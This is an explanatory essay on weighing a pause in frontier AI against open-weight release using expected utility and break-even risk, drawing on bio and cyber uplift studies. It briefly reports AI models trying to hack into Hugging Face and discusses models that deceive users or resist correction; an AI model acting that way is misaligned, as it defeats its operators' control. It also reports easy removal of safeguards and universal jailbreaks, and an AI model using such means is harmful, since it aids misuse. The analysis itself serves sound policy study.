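# Expected utility and the choice between pausing frontier AI and releasing its weights

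## The two options and how expected utility compares them

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at the time. The few companies that train such models, and the governments that could regulate them, get two opposite pieces of advice. One is to pause, which means to stop training more capable models and keep existing ones private. The other is open-weight release, which means to publish a trained model so that anyone can download it. People who favour a pause point to the catastrophes that a more capable system might cause, while those who favour release point to the research, competition and access that most of the world misses out on when models are private. Both camps are making claims about how probable different results are and how good or bad they would be. Expected utility theory is the standard way to put such claims on one scale, by weighting the value of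 each possible result by its probability.

### What publishing the weights changes

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training finds these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, which anyone who obtains the file does not have to pay.

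Most people use frontier models without holding the weights. The developer keeps them on its own servers, and users send requests through a website or an API (an interface for other people's software). This lets the developer watch for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a flaw for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. But Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that hosted access may also centralise control, expose users' prompts to the provider, and shut people out through price or eligibility rules.

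A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model. Anyone who downloads it can copy it, run it on their own machines, train it further on data of their choosing (fine-tuning) and pass the altered version on. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that a later fix reaches only the downstream developers who choose to install it. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Release is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have made, whereas a developer that keeps its model private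 can still release it later.

Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source. Most open-weight releases omit the training data and the full training code, so a downloader can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. A downloader may also be unable to use the largest models, which need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open weights to concentrate among well-resourced actors. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of access from internal use through hosted access to the release of weights, data and code together, and places the critical boundary where the weights become public. That boundary suits this comparison because the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model after that point.

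### What stops in a pause

The word "pause" is unclear until someone specifies who stops, what they stop doing and for how long. A developer might stop training a more capable model, stop using a finished model in its own research, or stop releasing models to customers, and it can do one of these without the others. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the US developer Anthropic had put off the first and largest stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on that model's successors, which restricts internal use but not training. Smaller-scale research continued during this time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

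Below, a pause means a halt to training more capable frontier models, during which existing weights stay private. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), mostly uses the word for a delay between when a system of human-level generality or beyond is technically ready and when its makers deploy it at scale. Safety researchers can study the finished system during that delay, which they can't do during a training halt, so his results about short pauses don't automatically apply here.

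How long a pause can last depends heavily on who imposes it. A single front-runner can use its lead to take extra precautions, but, as Bostrom observes, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and may outlast its purpose. An international prohibition could last longest, and carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. A six-week delay at one company and a decades-long treaty are different options, so an expected utility comparison should assign them separate values.

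Whether to go on developing and whether to publish weights are separate decisions, which gives four combinations:

| | Withhold the weights | Publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep developing** | Offer hosted access and train the next model (OpenAI and Anthropic with their flagship models) | Publish the model and train the next one (the Chinese developer DeepSeek) |
| **Stop developing** | Pause | Publish the latest model and train nothing more capable (no well-known frontier example) |

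"Pause or release" compares the bottom left of this table with the top right. Those corners differ in two ways at once, and the comparison leaves out the other two cells. Much of the commercial frontier sits in the top left. The bottom right combines a pause with release, which someone could coherently want if they fear the next generation of models but think the present one fairly harmless. The cells describe decisions about particular models, so one company can occupy several. For example, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and kept its flagship models private.

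### Expected utility and the break-even risk

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice under the theory. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so leaving it is better. Similarly, two people can agree that a safe release is best, a pause second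 and a catastrophe worst, yet disagree about what to do because they differ on how much better each outcome is than the next.

Here is the same calculation for release and pause, with invented numbers:

| Option | Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Goes well | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| Release | Goes badly | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause | Average over whatever follows | 1 | 70 | 70 |

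Release wins, 80 to 70. At what risk would it stop winning? Write G for the value if release goes well, L for the value if it goes badly, S for the expected value under a pause, and p for the probability that release goes badly. Release is the better choice when

(1 − p) × G + p × L > S

Collecting the terms in p gives G − p × (G − L) > S, and so

p < (G − S) / (G − L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options tie. The numerator is the utility a successful release gains over a pause, and the denominator is the difference in utility between success and disaster. In the table, the break-even risk is (100 − 70) / (100 − 0), or 30%. The formula is informative when G is greater than S and S is greater than L. If a pause were worth more than a successful release, pausing would be better at any level of risk, and if a pause were worse than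 the disaster, releasing would be.

Multiplying all three values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the break-even risk, so the choice of units does not matter. But the break-even risk depends heavily on how bad the disaster is relative to the other outcomes. Lowering L from 0 to −900 while holding G and S fixed reduces it from 30% to 3%. Much of the apparent disagreement about probabilities is actually disagreement about L.

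S also needs care, because a disaster can still happen during a pause. Suppose that another developer causes the same disaster during the pause with probability 0.1, and that otherwise the pause is still worth 70. With L at −900, S becomes 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × (−900) = −27, and the break-even risk of release rises from 3% to 12.7%. That increase of 9.7 percentage points is almost equal to the 10% risk that existed without the release. This is the arithmetic behind the idea of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it.

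Comparing only a pause with release leaves out two other combinations, including continued development with private weights. The advantage of release over a pause is the sum of two differences: what continuing development adds when the weights stay private, and what publishing them adds when development continues. Suppose continuing with private weights is worth 90, release 80 and a pause 70. Release beats a pause by 10, because continuing development adds 20 and publishing the weights subtracts 10. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the 10-point margin that publishing is wise.

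Published models tend to cover one of these differences at a time. Commey starts from a laboratory that already has a model with both harmful and beneficial uses, and compares four policies, from controlled hosted access to minimally restricted open weights. He ranks them by expected benefits minus expected harms over time, minus a one-off loss for whatever nobody can take back. Each policy ranks first under some assumptions, but none of them halts development. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with launching it later or never, and does not model the release of weights.

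His simplest calculation is a special case of the formula above. It measures value in remaining years of life for people now alive, with G at 1,400 years, S at 40 and L at 0, which gives a break-even risk of about 97%. The formula also applies to open-weight release, but the 1,400-year figure applies only if publishing this particular model is what brings those years about. If a release added one year to the 40, the break-even risk would be about 2.4%.

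A second reason for caution about the 97% is that Bostrom's figure of 40 years is the value of never launching, whereas a pause is temporary. If a launch after the pause carried a 10% risk, and one ignored the deaths in the meantime, S would be 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years, and the break-even risk of launching today would fall from 97% to 10%. The formula has no separate terms for the length of the wait, the deaths during it, or how fast the risk declines. S has to account for all of these, so most of the work is in estimating S before applying the formula.

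The formula also leaves out learning, since it treats p as fixed and the choice as made only once. Bostrom argues in a later and richer model that if tests during a pause can reveal how dangerous a system is, the chooser should adopt a policy of launching when the results look good and waiting when they do not. A developer that has already published its weights can still learn, but can no longer respond by withholding them. The formula also omits other actors. Rivals' actions affect both S and p, and may depend on whether the chooser pauses or publishes.

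The comparison also needs a source for p. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of rational choice between means, but *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Imprecise probabilities are the most immediate problem here. Using a break-even risk helps somewhat, since one need only judge whether the true risk is above or below it. But if credible estimates range from 1% to 50% and the break-even risk is 30%, the method doesn't determine which option is better.

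### Who is choosing

G, L and S are values *to someone*, and the answer can change with the chooser even when everybody agrees on the facts.

In Commey's model, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus some fraction of the harm it causes, whereas a social planner counts all the harm and all the benefit. In the example where L is −900, the break-even risk is 3%. If a laboratory bears only a tenth of that loss, with G and S unchanged, its L is −90 and its break-even risk rises to about 16%, so it will accept risks that the planner would refuse. But the laboratory also misses much of the benefit of a release, because people who download a free model pay nothing for it. If G is worth only 75 to the laboratory instead of 100, and L is still −90, its break-even risk falls back to about 3%. Private incentives can therefore lead to too much publishing or too little, depending on the business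 model.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that deploying a dangerous system could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole at risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks. Because the paper is about deployment, this finding is relevant to whether to continue but offers little guidance on whether to publish the weights.

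A government can count the harms and benefits to its whole population, and it can bind every laboratory on its territory but not those of a rival state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead and one behind, and gives each its own threshold for pausing while the other keeps racing. The leader may find it rational to pause, because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind still sees more to gain from closing the gap. If both states fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

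S depends on who is choosing. Only the governments able to stop the training of the next model, all acting together, could choose a world in which nobody trains it, so only for them is S the value of that world. For a laboratory pausing alone, S is the value of a world in which its rivals carry on. It is therefore a mistake to compute S for a coordinated halt and use the result to argue that one company should pause. It is also a mistake to reject a treaty because a lone company's pause would achieve little. Bostrom warns that nobody has full control over the timing of advanced AI, so the coordinated chooser is hypothetical for now, and S should also include whatever is lost in establishing that coordination.

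## What releasing weights gains and what it risks

Using the break-even formula requires estimating what a successful release adds and how a release could end in disaster. The simplest comparison is between publishing a finished model's weights and offering hosted access to it, with everything else held fixed. Customers can use the model either way, so most of its value as a product cancels out, leaving what people gain or lose from having the weights themselves. Both the gains and the losses are smaller if an equally capable model is already free to download.

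### What people can do with the file

Independent safety researchers perhaps have the strongest case for needing the weights. Those who work on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, often have to read and alter the weights, which an API does not allow. Tse and colleagues count this research among the main benefits of openness, along with realistic attack exercises and outside checks on developers' claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research depends on access to weights. A developer can provide part of this benefit without publishing the weights, by giving vetted researchers controlled access. Full publication also allows work by people no developer would have thought to vet, but the value of that work is very hard to estimate.

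Lower cost is one of the easier benefits of releasing weights to measure. AISI compared prices on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, cost $6.12. In another pair, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, which reflect how efficiently each company built its model and what margin it wants, as well as whether the weights are open. But once weights are public, rival hosts can offer the same model, which should keep its price close to the cost of running it, for attackers as well as for other users.

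Privacy matters most to organisations with sensitive data. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer and can keep working without an internet connection. The developer also cannot change or discontinue the model the hospital is using. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can adapt open models to languages and professions that a commercial developer would neglect. For the largest models, these benefits go mainly to organisations that can afford the hardware.

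Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so they drew on studies of open science and open-source software. A European Commission study credited open science with €65–95 billion a year of EU GDP, and an econometric study estimated that open-source software would contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. Neither figure can be applied to a single model release. Open-source software has built up over decades, much of it runs on cheap computers, and the estimate covers all of it together. One frontier model adds something only until a better one is available. Özcan and colleagues also report that in July 2025, general-purpose models less than a year old made up half of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. That shows demand, but download counts don't measure how much people gained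 from using the models.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, approached US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs over the alleged theft of US research. Much of the technology industry responded by signing Nvidia's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. OpenAI signed later, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the total at 235 companies by early August.

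The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. Much of their case is about dependence on closed models. A business that builds on a hosted model can become locked into one supplier and lose the capabilities it has developed, which holding the weights would prevent. If many firms can adapt and serve the same model, competition lowers prices and spreads the gains. The signatories also argue that dependence is a safety risk, because closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if the world relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. With open models, many more people can look for flaws. The signatories give no figures for any of these effects.

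The claim about concentrated power is the hardest of these to value. If one company or state could use advanced AI to dominate everyone else, spreading the technology might prevent a loss as large as the ones critics of release fear. However, publishing weights only spreads the use of an existing model. Whoever has the money and chips to train the next one keeps that advantage, so any protection fades unless developers keep releasing new models.

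Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a statement, which called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the counterexample of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while mounting a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks the results should show whether open ones pose a greater risk.

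Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed labs stand to benefit from scrutiny of open models. Critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms from competition. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to the people who run downloaded models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release.

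### How much protection a release gives up

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the monitoring, account bans and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) that a developer can impose on hosted access. The model's trained refusals remain, but they are fragile. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

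Someone only has to remove a model's safeguards once. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do this and republish the model for people who lack the skill. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes has that effect.

Some models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

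Closed models are not secure either. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI, another nonprofit, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

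How much protection is lost by publishing the weights therefore depends on how well the hosted safeguards would have worked. Publication removes little if nine in ten users find those safeguards no obstacle, but a lot if they work as well as Opus 4.7's did in SaferAI's test. So the case against release grows stronger as hosts fix jailbreaks and improve their safeguards, even when the open model stays the same.

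The value of lost monitoring is harder to see because the developer loses information, such as a pattern of suspicious questions from a customer who returns day after day. Tse and colleagues note that developers of open models also cannot ensure that generated text and images carry a watermark, which makes disinformation harder to trace to its source.

Developers could learn much about these losses by attacking their own models before release. Ordinary tests of a safeguarded model give only a lower bound on what someone who downloads it could make it do. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating the worst case, and describe research in which scientists adapted open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with existing open and closed models. Few developers design their tests for open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov,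 Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria, and most met none.

Release practices may be improving. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is also promising. Tse and colleagues report that models that never learned such material resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added afterwards, though they can still use hazardous information that a user supplies.

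### What the biology studies found

A pandemic is the standard example of a disaster large enough to outweigh the ordinary benefits of a release. By early 2025, language models were beating experts on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether such a model could help a beginner with laboratory work.

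*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and assigned 76 to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no protocols, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

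Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.759). A larger share of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis they had not planned in advance pooled all the tasks and estimated a roughly 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

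So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore gives little reason to abandon an earlier belief that models might double a novice's chances, but it is evidence against a fivefold increase, since the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates has an upper limit of 2.62.

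The trial used closed models with their safety classifiers off, so its conditions were fairly close to those of a person running a downloaded model of similar ability. It left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also face. The models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. There is some reason to expect that newer models would produce a different result. The nonprofit SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security Newswire reports. The barriers therefore included wrong advice, which a better model could remove, as well as a lack of hands-on skill.

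The measured effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models still got most answers wrong.

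The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A tool that depends less on its user's judgment could therefore help novices much more. AI agents can increasingly do biological design work by themselves and help experts try far more designs, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how much models help experts, who would face fewer of the practical obstacles that stopped the novices.

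Even a precise figure for laboratory uplift would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Guerra stresses that information is one small step in a long process, since an attacker must also acquire materials, build and test the agent, and release it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If the likelihood were otherwise 1% a year (an invented figure), it would be about 2% given such a result. The extra percentage point would cover all use of AI, hosted and downloaded, so a single release would account for only part of it. Most outbreaks would also fall far short of the worst case.

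### Cyberattack and defence

The cyber evidence is more recent. AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. At every level, it performed similarly to Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

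AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, later examined Kimi K3. They concluded that it can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network, The Decoder reports. It did much worse on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the most cyber-capable comparison models managed it in 20 on average, according to TechInformed. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the US closed models, NIST explains, so the comparison measures ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on.

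These results show that people can download a model with real offensive skill. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the tests didn't measure how often the model would succeed against a company that monitors its network. AISI also cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps in ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

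Nvidia and the other signatories, who support release, argue that defenders can only detect and simulate AI-assisted attacks if they have models of comparable ability. They have at least one good example. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to hack into it in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

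Papadatos seems right that speed matters more than access. An organisation that takes months to install a fix gains little from a model that finds the flaw in an hour, and the attacker has the same model. But hosted access can't fully replace open weights for defenders. A model that refuses nearly every offensive task may also refuse a security team that needs to reproduce an attack, and the team may not want to send its logs to an outside company. The balance probably differs between a large technology firm and a small hospital, and the defence of Hugging Face is evidence mainly about large technology firms.

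### Does release make loss of control more likely?

Loss of control is the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Unlike misuse, it does not require a person who wants to do harm. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models, so this judgment deserves some scrutiny.

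The attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, which shows that a system can act outside its proper limits even when its weights have not been published. Publishing weights may even help, since outside researchers can search a model for dangerous tendencies that its developer missed.

However, Tse and colleagues themselves describe several ways that releasing weights could make loss of control more likely. Fine-tuning can accidentally erode safety training, a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the products built on it, and fixes do not reach every copy. All of this would apply to a model that tended to deceive its users or resist correction. If someone discovered this tendency after release, nobody could shut down all the copies. Amodei also says that open weights may increase the danger of serious alignment problems, in which a model's goals differ from what its developers intended.

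How much the lack of evidence should count depends on how likely evidence was to turn up if the effect were real. Suppose someone starts at 50% that release worsens loss of control. If a real effect would have come to light by now with probability 0.9, finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 9%. If that probability is only 0.1, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Open weights look closer to the second case, because nobody can monitor downloaded models centrally and few developers run evaluations suited to open release. Tse and colleagues are probably right that evidence is lacking, but that is a weak basis for setting the added risk at zero.

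### Which payoffs have numbers

Hardly any of these payoffs has a number that could go directly into the break-even formula. The price difference comes closest, because the saving per task can be multiplied by the number of tasks. The cyber scores and laboratory completion rates measure ability under test conditions. Turning them into expected harm requires estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. The forecasters' link between uplift and outbreaks is one such estimate, and it rests on judgment about a trial that nobody has run.

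The other payoffs, including the largest, are guesses. They include the benefits of research by unvetted outsiders, privacy, and less concentrated power, and the harms of lost monitoring and any added risk of losing control. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is also a guess. Two well-informed people could easily differ by a factor of ten over the probability that a release contributes to a pandemic, or over the value of preventing one company from dominating AI. Either disagreement would matter far more than the difference between $15 and $6 a task.

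## How much risk the gains can justify

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about whether to go ahead. Published arguments imply maximum acceptable risks ranging from 97% to less than one in a million. Most of that spread comes from what people count as a gain or a loss. Someone who counts years of life for people alive now can justify very large risks. Someone who counts only consumption can usually justify much smaller ones, and someone who counts all future generations can justify almost no extra risk to move faster.

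The models behind these limits concern launching advanced AI, not publishing weights, so the limits need rescaling before anyone applies them to a release.

### Counting years of life

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, counting only the interests of people who already exist. His go/no-go model, the source of the 97% break-even risk, compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He estimates that people have 40 years left without it by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73. He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who always faced that rate would live 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

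On these figures, launching raises life expectancy if the risk that everyone dies immediately is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If ageing turned out to be hard to treat and a successful launch gave people only 60 more years, compared with 40 without it, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives. If each year after a successful launch were worth two of today's, the limit would rise to about 67% in the 60-year case and about 99% in the 1,400-year case.

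Two further adjustments lower the limits. Bostrom introduces them in later models, where he looks for the best launch date, but they apply just as well to the choice between now and never. One is pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At a rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 of today's years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The other is diminishing returns to a longer life. Health economists have estimated how people trade length of life against risk, and from their work Bostrom takes a middle value of 0.26 for the curvature of utility, which means that the value of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74. With his formulas and middle values, the limits are as follows:

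| Assumption | Success gives 1,400 years | Success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Years after success are twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| Time preference of 3% a year | 44% | 15% |
| All three adjustments | 61% | 47% |

Time preference makes the most difference. A modestly impatient person who expects life after the launch to be no better than life now should refuse a launch with a 50% risk, even if success means living for 1,400 years.

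The curvature of 0.26 may also be too low. Someone with that curvature would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their remaining life. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip on those terms, and many would probably refuse at a much lower risk. Under the same type of utility function, someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to double their remaining life would accept at most about 42% for the 1,400-year prize, even with no time preference.

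These are averages over everyone alive, and individuals would choose differently. Suppose a launch would add 20 years to every life. By the simple formula, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while a person with 60 years left should accept only 25%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable and secure, though a launch exposes all of them to the same risk.

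The probability in this model also covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, not all the ways AI could go wrong. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave survivors, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the limits above. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and in the online version of the paper he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

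### Counting consumption

Longer life is only one possible benefit of advanced AI, and a speculative one. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts instead from economic growth. In its first model, consumption per person grows by 10% a year while society uses the AI, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of human extinction, a figure Jones says he made up for illustration. After 40 years, consumption is e^(0.1 × 40), or about 55 times its starting level, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01 × 40), or about 67%. Would it be rational to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards?

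The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, which economists describe as a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones gives death a utility of zero. He then sets the value of being alive from American data, in which a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. On that scale, the gamble looks like this:

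| | Log utility | Coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a year at today's consumption | 6 | 6 |
| Utility of a year at 55 times today's consumption | 10 | 6.98 |
| The same, times the 67% chance of survival | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Break-even risk for a one-off 55-fold rise | 40% | 14% |

A person with log utility should take the gamble, since 6.7 is more than 6. A person with a coefficient of 2 should refuse it, because their utility can't rise above 7 however much they consume, and the average American is already at 6. Even infinite wealth would add only one unit, while extinction would take away six, so no economic gain could justify a risk of extinction greater than one in seven.

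A coefficient of 2 still allows some use of the AI. Each additional year of use raises consumption by 10% and exposes everyone to a 1% risk of death, which is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. That ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer. With log utility it reaches ten only after the 55-fold increase, but with a coefficient of 2 it reaches ten once consumption has risen by 57%. Jones therefore finds that society should stop after four and a half years, after running a total risk of 4%.

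These results are very sensitive to the annual risk, which is a made-up number. If it is 2% instead of 1%, another year of use is worthwhile only while the ratio is below five. The average American's ratio is already higher than that, so even with log utility, the best period of use falls from 40 years to zero.

Jones notes that poorer people should be willing to risk more. For someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 who consumes half as much as the average American, a year of life is worth only two and a half times their annual consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, they would want to use the AI for about five years, for a total risk of roughly 10%, while the average American would want to stop at once.

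In a second model, Jones replaces the annual risk with a single risk at the moment of adoption, which makes his results easier to compare with Bostrom's. He also lets AI save lives. In the versions with longer lives, it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
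|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, the limit for infinite consumption is 7.1% here rather than one in seven, because in this model people get 2% richer each year even without AI, which leaves less for AI to add.

Longer lives raise the limits so much because the ceiling on utility applies to each year of life, not to the total over a lifetime. Making a rich person richer adds at most one unit to each year they live, while giving them another year adds six or seven. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live.

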